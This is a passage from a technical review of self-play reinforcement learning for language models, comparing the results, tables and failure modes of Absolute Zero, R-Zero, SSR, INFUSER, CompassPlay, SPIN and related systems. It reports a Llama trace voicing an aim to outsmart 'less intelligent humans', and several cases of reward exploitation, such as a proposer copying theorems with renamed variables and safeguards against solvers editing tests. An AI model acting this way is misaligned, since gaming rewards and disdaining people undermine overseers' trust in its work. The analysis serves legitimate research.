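Zhao and colleagues compare each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, instead of using GRPO. A problem the solver fails on every attempt therefore still affects its training, because those attempts score below the average for that kind of task. SPIRAL similarly keeps a separate average for each game and role.

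The table compares models based on Qwen2.5-7B. The overall score averages three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, weighting the two subjects equally.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| with Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| with 57,000 human-curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
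| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| with Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues report that Absolute Zero beat the best earlier model by 1.8 points (50.4 to 48.6), but the two models had different starting points. When Absolute Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 1.8 points below that earlier model and matched the instruction-tuned version that Qwen's developers released. This is still a strong result, because Absolute Zero used no human-written problems.

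The evidence for transfer from code to mathematics is stronger. Absolute Zero, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Two other models that started from the same base model but trained on 22,000 curated coding problems gained 3.6 and 4.6 points.

Among the coding models, larger ones gained more. Overall scores rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker at these tasks, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-curated mathematics problems.

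Training on a narrower range of tasks also lowered the score. With deduction tasks alone, the plain 7B model scored 43.3 instead of 46.8. It scored 43.8 when the proposer was given a fixed prompt instead of its own past tasks.

The Llama model also produced some reasoning that worried Zhao and colleagues. In one trace, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this the "uh-oh moment" and argue that self-improving systems still need oversight, even if people no longer write the tasks. The sentence alone is weak evidence that the model had acquired such a goal, since a proposer is rewarded for writing puzzles that a machine often fails. But nobody had asked the model to express contempt for humans, and the reward would not have discouraged it, because Python checks only the tasks and answers.

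### R-Zero

R-Zero extends the method to mathematics questions that no interpreter can check. Huang and colleagues start with two copies of one model and train them separately:

1. The proposer trains for five steps against a frozen solver, which answers each question ten times. It earns the most when half the answers agree with the most common one.
2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and records the most common answer as the label.
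3. The solver trains for 15 steps on these questions, with the labels as the answer key.
4. The cycle repeats with the new solver.

These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, after three iterations for R-Zero:

| Starting model | Before | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
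| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

R-Zero did better than Absolute Zero on every model, but it was trained on mathematics, while Absolute Zero was trained on code. The size of R-Zero's gain is slightly uncertain because, for the 4B model, the table implies 7.4 points and the paper's abstract gives 6.5.

Huang and colleagues also trained the 4B model on human-labelled mathematics problems. Averaging their benchmark scores gives 50.6 for the labelled data, 49.9 for R-Zero and 51.0 for a mixture of the two. Training with R-Zero first and then on the labelled data worked better still, beating labelled data alone by 2.35 points.

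The labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues took GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions from each iteration as correct and found that 79% of R-Zero's labels were right in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Gemini as judge gave lower figures:

| Iteration | Labels correct | Benchmark average | Labels correct, shared weights | Benchmark average, shared weights |
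|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The two judges' figures for the third iteration differ by 14 points, so neither gives an exact rate, but both show a steady decline. The solver was still improving when, by Gemini's count, about half its labels were wrong.

Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the fall in the fourth iteration. A 0.6B model started to decline after its first iteration, when 70.6% of the labels were correct, while the 4B model kept improving until only 48.8% were. This comparison doesn't rule out label errors as the main cause, since a smaller model may tolerate fewer of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may also lose variety or amplify their own biases by training only on text they have generated.

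The last two columns come from a version in which one network both proposes and solves the problems. Its scores fell from the second iteration on, and its labels were less accurate throughout. Huang and colleagues suspect that the solver is overconfident because it judges questions from the same model. Absolute Zero also uses one network for both roles, but its reported runs show no comparable decline, perhaps because its answers come from Python rather than a vote.

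Huang told VentureBeat that R-Zero is "a proof of concept" and acknowledged that declining label quality is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

### Planting and repairing bugs

Wei and colleagues trained SSR, their software-repair system, on a much larger scale. They started from a version of Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Each run used 512 H100 GPUs and lasted 150 steps, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

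The proposer gets a real code repository with its dependencies installed but no instructions for running the tests, so it has to find the tests and write a script to run them before it can plant a bug. Automatic checks confirm that the chosen tests passed on the original code, that enough of them fail with the bug in place, and that the weakened tests hide some of those failures. Another check restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file makes no failing test pass, the file was irrelevant to the bug and the system rejects the proposal.

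The system deletes the repository's history before the solver starts, so the solver cannot look up the original code. It also restores the original test files before marking, so the solver cannot pass by editing them. A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix, which adds mistakes that a programmer might plausibly make.

The model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, SSR scored higher than a comparison model trained on the same repositories with human-curated issue descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe issues in English, and SSR saw no such descriptions during self-play, so it was not just learning the benchmarks' format. The paired standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2%, so the total gain is well outside it, but a small lead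 over the comparison model at any one point in training could be noise.

Results depended on how the proposer was told to create bugs. Simply asking for bugs produced trivial one-line edits, such as changing a starting value from 0 to 1, and worked worst. Asking the proposer to remove large pieces of code worked better, and combining these removals with bugs made by undoing past changes to the repository worked best.

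Wei and colleagues also trained each role alone. Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at fixing them. Training only on repairs, with bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, helped less than full self-play. They conclude that training needs a supply of bugs that evolves with the model. The earlier finding that solve-rate feedback added almost nothing suggests that new bugs help even when the proposer gets no reward for making them suitably hard.

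### Programs with machine-checked proofs

A test covers only the cases someone thought to include. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces tests with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The proposer writes a specification, which describes the permitted inputs and what must be true of the output. The solver writes a program and any proof steps Verus needs. If Verus accepts it, the program meets the specification on every permitted input.

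The guarantee depends on what the specification requires. If it requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A proposer rewarded for acceptable problems might learn to write such specifications, but this system trains only the solver, so the proposer earns no reward.

The solver attempts each specification ten times. The system labels it easy if at least 80% of the attempts succeed, medium if at least 20% but less than 80% do, hard if some but less than 20% do, and impossible if none do. The proposer receives twelve labelled examples and a request for a new problem at one of these levels. The proposer's weights stay the same, but it adapts to the solver because the examples and labels change.

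Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, so Wilf and colleagues do not penalise failures. In each iteration, they restart from the original model and train it to imitate accepted solutions, using at most one per problem.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, and the main one took about a day on eight GPUs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over five seeds. In the first three rows, the system trained on the benchmark's own specifications but never on human-written solutions. In the last two, it trained on Dafny2Verus and had not seen the test problems.

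| Test | Prompting only | Training without new problems | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| MBPP | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |
| MBPP, unseen | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval, unseen | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 9.6 times, comes from the MBPP row and compares self-play with a model that had become worse than prompting alone. The unseen tests, where self-play improved on the next-best method by 2.3 and 1.5 times, are a better measure of general skill.

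Removing the verifier and training on every attempt cut the Dafny2Verus score from 65.6 to 31.8. Showing the proposer the same examples every time cut it to 55.0, and removing the difficulty labels cut it to 60.2. The proposer controlled difficulty only loosely, as the solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard.

Updating the examples as the solver improved also helped. With 1,000 new problems in total, the Dafny2Verus score was 21.0 when the proposer wrote them all at once and 42.3 when it wrote them over five iterations. Increasing the number of problems per iteration from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the score from 59.5 to 74.3.

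### Other ways to check the answer

Most of the remaining systems differ in who decides whether an answer is right.

Chen and colleagues used a majority vote in their arithmetic game, but for programming they had the proposer write five unit tests for each problem. A 3B model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations, and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. A control run that rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. Learning the format could therefore account for most of the improvement on linear equations but little of it on multiplication.

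Kuba and colleagues trained a 3B model with Language Self-Play, in which a reward model scores the answers, and compared it with the original model on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better in 40.6% of comparisons. This is an improvement because ties were possible, and the original model would win only a third of comparisons against itself. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written requests won 40.9%.

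OPT-Zero, the system in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trains an 8B model to turn practical planning problems into equations and code. The proposer writes a description of a problem, such as choosing what a factory should produce, together with its equations and a program that solves them. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, computes the best value from the equations, and the solver has to reach the same value from the description alone. Gurobi cannot check whether the description matches the equations, but the system discards problems that the solver never gets right, which should remove many mismatches. After 15 iterations, OPT-Zero averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for StepORLM, which was trained on 50,000 annotated examples.

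*SAGE* makes the proposer predict the answer to its own problem. The proposer is rewarded only if it is right and the solver is wrong, which removes the reward for problems that neither can solve. Python checks the programming problems and an outside language model grades the mathematics. Models of 1B to 4B parameters gained up to 10 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present PasoDoble in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*. Its proposer writes each question and its reference answer with help from pretraining text. They report that the method can improve mathematical reasoning.

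| System | What decides correctness | Same weights for both roles | Outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | yes | none |
| R-Zero | majority vote | no | none |
| SSR | tests chosen by the proposer | yes | code repositories |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | formal verifier | no, proposer untrained | starting specifications |
| Self-Questioning | majority vote or proposer's tests | yes | none |
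| Language Self-Play | reward model | yes | none |
| SPICE | answer taken from a document | yes | documents |
| PasoDoble | proposer's answer | no | pretraining text |
| SAGE | Python or an outside model | two model instances | none |
| OPT-Zero | optimiser | yes | none |

Wei and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue for outside text. A person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python, but not the knowledge in real codebases that Python's rules don't imply. They also cite SPICE as outperforming systems without outside text.

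Outside text also widens the range of questions. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, generated 1,000 questions under each of several conditions and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct kinds of question in a set. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, the two highest scores among the four models compared. The best method of supplying human-written examples scored 29.1. More capable proposers therefore still benefit from examples of what people ask.

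The same basic design has spread to other kinds of model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that reason about images. *MM-Zero* adds a third role, which writes code to draw the picture that a question needs.

### What training the proposer adds

Four of these papers compare a trained proposer with an untrained one.

| System and test | Trained proposer | Untrained proposer |
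|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero 7B, code and mathematics | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| R-Zero 4B, mathematics | 49.9 | 45.0 |
| R-Zero 8B, mathematics | 53.7 | 52.1 |
| OPT-Zero 8B, optimisation | 81.6 | 75.1 |
| Self-Questioning 3B, multiplication | 94.8 | 93.4 |
| Self-Questioning 3B, linear equations | 60.0 | 56.3 |
| Self-Questioning 3B, programming | 39.1 | 34.3 |

Training the proposer improved results in every comparison. In Absolute Zero, however, it accounts for only 1.4 points of a 7-point gain, and Zhao and colleagues write that it may not be the most critical factor for now. In R-Zero, it accounts for two-thirds of the gain for the 4B model and a third for the 8B model.

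Some of these differences are less reliable than they appear. Chen and colleagues' figures come from updating the proposer every five steps, the schedule they found worked best overall. When they updated it at every step, the model scored 55.6 on linear equations, slightly below the 56.3 it reached with no proposer updates. On multiplication, the difference between the best schedule and no updates is within the variation between runs.

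In OPT-Zero, the proposer has to write correct equations and code, so training it also gives the shared model practice at the solver's job. A model trained only in the proposer role scored 69.1, compared with 59.9 for the standard Qwen3-8B. The 6.5-point benefit in the table may therefore come partly from this extra practice and partly from better problems.

*SAGE* provides the strongest evidence for competition. Removing the opponent but keeping the rewards that Python could check reduced the improvement by 40% to 70%. Removing the opponent is a bigger change than leaving a proposer untrained, because it removes the signal about what the solver finds hard. *Propose, Solve, Verify* shows that a system can use this signal without a competing proposer. Its difficulty labels added 2.4 points on average across its benchmarks, and its changing examples added 4.6.

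A proposer helps by providing new, varied problems near the solver's level. Training the proposer with reinforcement learning is one way to get such problems, but it gives the proposer an incentive to exploit its reward. Results so far do not show that a proposer without this training would do much worse if it had good prompts and up-to-date information about the solver.

### Benchmark gains and rematches

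Yu and colleagues criticize self-play studies for relying on benchmark scores as their main evidence and saying little about how the training data changes. Benchmark scores are also poor evidence about cycling. In Core War, champions improved against outside opponents while still beating one another in cycles, and the same could happen while a model's score on a mathematics test rises.

The R-Zero paper includes a small set of rematches, in which Huang and colleagues gave questions from each of the first three proposers to all three solvers and marked the answers against GPT-4o's.

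| | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer 1** | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| **Proposer 2** | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| **Proposer 3** | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

If the proposer and solver from each iteration count as one agent, as in the analysis of R-Diverse, agent 2 beats agent 1 by 4 points, and agent 3 beats agent 1 by 14 points and agent 2 by 8.5. These results do not form a cycle, and the cyclic part of the scores is only half a point. With 200 questions per set, a 4-point lead is within sampling error, and GPT-4o's mistakes may also distort the scores. The rematches stop at the third iteration, just before the benchmark scores fell. If a fourth agent had lost to the first, that would have been evidence of a cycle or a general decline, and its results against the other two could have helped tell which.

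The length of the runs also limits the evidence. Chen and colleagues report the best test score from the first 100 steps, which would hide any later fall. SSR improved steadily for 150 steps. On tasks like those in training, Absolute Zero's 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model had levelled off. R-Zero's larger models also took longer to decline, but Huang and colleagues found that models of every size they tested eventually did.

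Yu and colleagues found a similar limit in EasyRL, a system that trains on both human labels and labels it generates itself. A 7B model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three iterations, after which further training helped little or made the model worse.

The clearest declines in these runs occurred in systems that learn from their own answers. No declines were reported in runs that used Python, tests or an optimiser to check answers. This suggests that the method of checking may matter, but the systems also differ in their models, tasks, update rules and number of steps. Testing this would require an experiment that changes only how answers are checked.

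## Controlled tests of collapse and drift, and of the remedies

In a controlled experiment, Pu and colleagues kept the model and update rule fixed and changed only the rewards and the data gate, which admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

### Seven versions of one game

Each version trains Qwen3-4B-Base to predict what short Python programs print. The solver's reward is either grounded or based on self-consistency. Under self-consistency, each answer earns the fraction of the solver's 16 answers that agree with it. The proposer always earns 1 − s, where s is the solve rate measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer claimed when it wrote the program. With the gate off, the system accepts anything it can parse.

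Python complicates the experiment because the model saw plenty of it in pretraining and some programs print different things on different runs. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on a simplified version of the task, using a made-up language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Each expression in this language has exactly one value for given x and y. For example, MAX(x, MUL(y, 2)) is 8 when x = 3 and y = 4.

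The table gives the share of held-out problems that the solver got right.

| Gate | Proposer's s measured against | Solver's reward | Python | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | true output | grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | true output | self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | own claim | self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | true output | grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
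| Off | own claim | grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | true output | self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | own claim | self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the gate determined the outcome. Removing the grounded reward lowered the score by only four points when the gate was on, but even the fully grounded system ended below 1% when it was off. Tests of input prediction and code generation showed the same pattern.

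The gated self-consistency runs still depended on Python to check which problems were valid, although the solver never received the answers from it. R-Zero has no such outside check, since its filter only counts how many answers agree.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough under every reward they tried, and that no reward is enough without one. The second claim did not hold on the twin task, where solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about four points, and 0.58 without the gate is hard to distinguish from 0.61 with it. Solvers on the twin task collapsed only when they had neither a gate nor a grounded reward. The researchers reply that an interpreter with only one possible output per expression already acts as a gate. That may explain the grounded runs, but the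 same interpreter did not prevent collapse in the self-consistency runs.

### Two routes to collapse

The self-consistency runs collapsed because the reward is highest for whichever answer is already most common. Suppose 12 of the solver's 16 answers to a problem are 7 and the other four are 9. Each 7 gets a reward of 0.75 and each 9 gets 0.25, so GRPO gives them advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The update makes 7 more likely whether or not it is correct. In the ungated Python runs, the gap between the solver's self-consistency reward and its true accuracy reached nearly 1.0, the largest possible value, within about 200 steps.

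Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, corrupted problems earned higher rewards than clean ones, so the reward did not limit their influence. This happened because the solver's answers agree most easily on ambiguous problems.

The grounded solvers failed for another reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depends on arbitrary details of execution, such as the order in which Python prints an unordered set of words. The solver can't predict that order by reasoning, so the reward carries little information. This explains why the solver would stop learning, but it doesn't fully explain why its accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%.

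A grounded proposer can speed up the collapse. Among the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the one whose proposer used Python's true outputs collapsed in fewer steps. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make the solver's answers converge faster, while nothing in the solver's reward makes them converge on the correct answer. With the gate on, a run with the same pair of rewards trained normally. The paradox may be specific to Python, since on the twin the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the run without it.

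### A leaking gate

The researchers also let a fixed share of failed programs through the gate, with neither role's reward grounded. A 5% leak was enough to make the training reward diverge from true accuracy. Accuracy on held-out output prediction fell only from 67% with no leak to 65% with a 20% leak, but it was 0.4% with a 40% leak.

A developer who watched only an average over a broader mix of tests would have missed even that failure, although the solver could no longer do the task it was training on. At a 40% leak, the average was 32.9%, slightly above its value before training, and it fell below that value only at a 70% leak. The training gap gives the earliest warning, but computing it requires true answers, which a system like R-Zero does not have.

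Theory for a fixed set of problems predicts that learning survives any leak rate of bad problems below 100%, as long as every valid problem still gets in. Self-play failed at much lower leak rates. Pu and colleagues attribute this to feedback, in which bad problems that enter the pool also change what the proposer writes next.

A leak may also do more damage when it starts late. In a run where the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%, accuracy at step 450 was 42%, compared with 67% without the leak. The run that leaked 5% from the start had also reached 67%. Alternatively, runs may vary enough that small differences between them mean little.

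### What changes inside Absolute Zero

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* repeats the training of Absolute Zero, a system that does not collapse, on coding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to study what the training changes in them.

One test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. Training that raises the 1% to 30% is a big improvement for a user who asks once, even though the model could already find the answer. Absolute Zero followed this pattern, beating the original model at small k but doing slightly worse at large k. The difference at large k was not statistically significant, so self-play did little damage, if any, to the range of problems the model could solve.

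The paper also argues that self-play cannot go beyond that range. Each update reweights answers the model has sampled, so an answer with zero probability can never gain any. But language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero. For answers with tiny probabilities, the paper's bound limits growth only to a constant factor per update, which could still allow a lot of growth over hundreds of updates.

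Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is, fell throughout training. This is often called entropy collapse, although the model here kept improving. Entropy fell more slowly when the proposer was not trained, probably because the shared weights were then updated only for the solver role. The proposer's text stayed more varied than the solver's. Rewarding the proposer for a 50% solve rate slightly lowered accuracy but had little effect on entropy.

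Training left about 46% of the 7B model's weights unchanged. In public models, ordinary reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning left fewer, but those models also differ in their training data. The paper raises the possibility that the share of unchanged weights affects how much a model forgets. A model that forgets could start losing again to old opponents, but the experiments do not measure forgetting.

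The researchers also sampled 800 questions from different stages of training and gave them to the trained 7B model and the original one. Later questions were harder, which is a sign of progress rather than a return to old questions, but a tunnel-vision challenger would produce the same trend.

### Anchoring generated bugs to real ones

Valid problems can still be unlike real ones. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the proposer edits a working Python function to introduce a bug and the solver repairs it. Unit tests can confirm that the bug breaks something and that the repair works, but not that the bug resembles one a programmer or a coding assistant would make.

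To measure this, the researchers made four buggy versions of each of 127 tasks. People planted the bugs in the first version and made the second by editing a language model's faulty attempt. The other two contain unedited mistakes by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. During ordinary self-play, the solver improved on all the proposer's bugs, but its repair rate on this benchmark rose and then fell, most of all on the two versions that people had worked on.

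The remedy, Anchored Self-Play, uses 900 reference bugs, a quarter from each of four sources. Some replace generated bugs in the solver's training. The proposer also earns a bonus when its edit resembles the reference edits more than its recent output does. A separate model measures resemblance by converting each edit into a vector and comparing it with the nearest reference vectors.

The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired in one attempt.

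| Training | Average | Human | Human-edited | Qwen | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 29.1 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Anchored, human references | 32.0 | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Anchored, model references | 34.5 | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| Anchored, all four sources | 36.1 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

(The averages for the two middle rows follow from the other columns. The paper's own table appears to have them the wrong way round.)

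Anchoring raised the average by seven points, but mainly on the language models' mistakes. On the 127 bugs that people wrote or edited, the gain was 1.3 points, or fewer than two bugs. The drift was also milder than the paper's summary implies. The original model averaged 25.8% overall and about 7% on each model's mistakes, so it must have repaired about 45% of the human bugs. Ordinary self-play repaired 48% of them. Self-play did worse than its own earlier checkpoints, but in these results it did not end up worse than the original model.

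Choi and colleagues report gains with as few as 50 reference bugs, but training also used 900 outside tasks, each with unit tests and a correct solution. The reference bugs come from the same four sources as the benchmark, so the results show that anchoring can direct self-play toward a known target. They are weaker evidence that it would help with bugs from a source the developers did not anticipate.

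### Rewarding the proposer for the solver's progress

Two systems replace the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a problem would teach the solver. They first work out which change to the solver's weights would improve its results on a small set of reference problems. They then work out which change a proposed problem would cause, and reward the proposer for the cosine of the angle between the two:

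$$\text{reward}(q) = \cos\big(g_{\text{reference}},\ g_q\big)$$

Suppose there are only two weights, and the reference problems push them in the direction (1, 0). A problem that pushes them in the direction (0.8, 0.6) gets a reward of 0.8, one that pushes them in the direction (0, 1) gets 0, and one that pushes them in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) gets −0.6. The solver could get each of the three right half the time, in which case a difficulty reward would be the same for all of them.

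Changing the reward in this way also changes the game, because the proposer no longer gains from the solver's failures. This mostly removes the conflict that makes best responses cycle. The two roles still have different goals, since the solver tries to answer the problems it is given and only the proposer aims at the reference set.

*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to questions based on 12,260 passages from science textbooks. The proposer writes both the question and its answer, and nothing checks the answer. But a question with a wrong answer will tend to push the solver in an unhelpful direction and so receive a lower reward. The reference set contains 800 science questions with known answers, and the solver never trains on them.

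These are the average scores of models trained from Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Training | General reasoning | Mathematics and physics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.1 | 39.3 | 50.6 |
| R-Zero | 37.1 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 52.6 |
| Absolute Zero | 37.6 | 30.3 | 39.9 | 53.2 |
| INFUSER | 40.6 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 53.3 |

INFUSER's lead is clearly larger than the variation between training runs only in general reasoning. Its three runs had a standard deviation of 2.8 points in mathematics and physics, where Absolute Zero did better with the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. SPICE, which also writes questions from documents, reported 38.8 in general reasoning with the 8B model.

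INFUSER also needs a fairly large reference set. With the 4B model, an untrained proposer gave an average of 33.2 over 14 benchmarks. Training the proposer with 100 or 200 reference questions lowered the average to 32.1 and 32.4, presumably because so few questions give a poor estimate of the right direction. With 800 questions the average was 33.5, only 0.4 points better than with the untrained proposer.

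The proposer's reward fell close to zero within about 20 iterations and stayed there. When the researchers froze the solver and used one fixed batch of documents, the reward rose from 0.00045 to 0.00082. So the proposer can learn to write more useful questions, but in normal training the solver learns from them at once and then needs different ones. Unlike cycling, this process improves the solver. GPT-5.4's lead over the original 8B model on the proposer's questions grew from 5.0 to 13.6 points, which suggests that the questions were becoming harder without becoming meaningless.

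*CompassPlay* needs far less outside data. It adds the reward to Absolute Zero's coding game and uses as its reference 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never sees. The table gives average accuracy late in training and the cost of a run.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
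| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

The difficulty reward helped with coding but not with mathematics. CompassPlay improved on it by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, but the mathematics gain is smaller than the 2.9-point standard deviation across CompassPlay's three runs. Computing the reward also takes extra time, so comparing the systems at equal GPU time is fairer. After 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. After 40 GPU-hours, it trailed in both.

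The reward can also backfire. In a second experiment, the system proved theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It had no outside reference solutions, so it showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used that proof as the reference. The proposer could earn the most reward by copying the theorem and renaming its variables. By iteration 75, 96% of the proposer's usable theorems were near-copies of the theorems it had been shown.

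Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original brought copying below 0.5%. This version reached the difficulty reward's final result with 40% fewer GPU-hours, but by the end it had proved only slightly more of the 3,323 target theorems (2,031 compared with 2,010, in one run of each). In the coding game, the proposer could not exploit the reference problems in this way because they were hidden from it.

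### Matching a fixed set of answers

Another family of methods has no proposer. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, in which a model learns to tell reference answers from those of its own previous version. For a reference answer y and the previous model's answer y′, training tries to increase the margin

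$$m = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y')}$$

where π is the probability that the new model gives an answer and π_old is the previous model's. The new model then becomes the opponent for the next round. Although the opponent keeps changing, the target does not, which removes the usual reason to cycle. The paper proves that training reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers. That distribution is therefore also the ceiling.

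SPIN raised a 7B model's average score on standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, using 50,000 examples from the UltraChat dataset. The paper describes the reference answers as human data, but ChatGPT generated UltraChat's dialogues, so part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) identifies two weaknesses. If the model's answer becomes identical to the reference answer, the margin is zero whatever the new model does, so the model learns nothing from that example. The margin also measures changes in probability rather than probability itself. If the reference answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 while that of the model's own answer falls from 0.10 to 0.09, the margin is positive, but the model is still 45 times as likely to write its own answer.

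Their version, T-SPIN, compares the new model's probabilities directly. It also trains the model to prefer its recent answers to those it gave before any self-play, so some signal remains when the recent answers match the reference. These are average scores over ten benchmarks, starting from 38.6:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
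| T-SPIN | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |
| T-SPIN without the initial answers | 39.8 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 |

T-SPIN used 50,000 reference answers and beat ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000, which scored 42.0. Almost nine-tenths of its improvement came from two of the ten benchmarks, which test grade-school mathematics and instruction following. Training without the initial answers (last row of the table) was slower and ended with a lower score, but the score did not decline in the later rounds as SPIN's did. The vanishing signal may therefore explain SPIN's slow progress better than its decline.

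*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) offers another explanation by showing that SPIN is equivalent to a game between the model and a reward function chosen to separate the model's answers from the reference answers. The reward has no size limit, so a few odd comparisons can dominate an update. The paper's alternative penalises large rewards, which keeps them within fixed limits. The paper also bounds the duality gap, but as with fictitious play, the bound applies to the average over all rounds and not to the final model.

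### Poor reward, poor filtering or too little information

These remedies address different suspected causes. CompassPlay and INFUSER are meant to fix the proposer's reward, while Pu and colleagues attribute the problem to the data that reaches the solver. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play stalls when the new data it generates contains nothing more for the model to learn.

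They define learnable information using the shortest description of the data that a learner with limited size and computing time could produce. This description consists of a model of the patterns and whatever the model fails to predict, and only the patterns count as learnable. A page of zeros and a page of random digits both have almost no learnable information. A page of worked algebra has much more, but it looks like noise to a learner too small to find the patterns.

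On this view, self-play can make progress without outside data because some problems are easier to set than to solve. Multiplying two large primes, for example, is much easier than recovering them from the product. But what the model already knows limits the supply of such problems. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend giving the system outside sources, letting the model grow, and making sure the proposer and verifier improve along with the solver.

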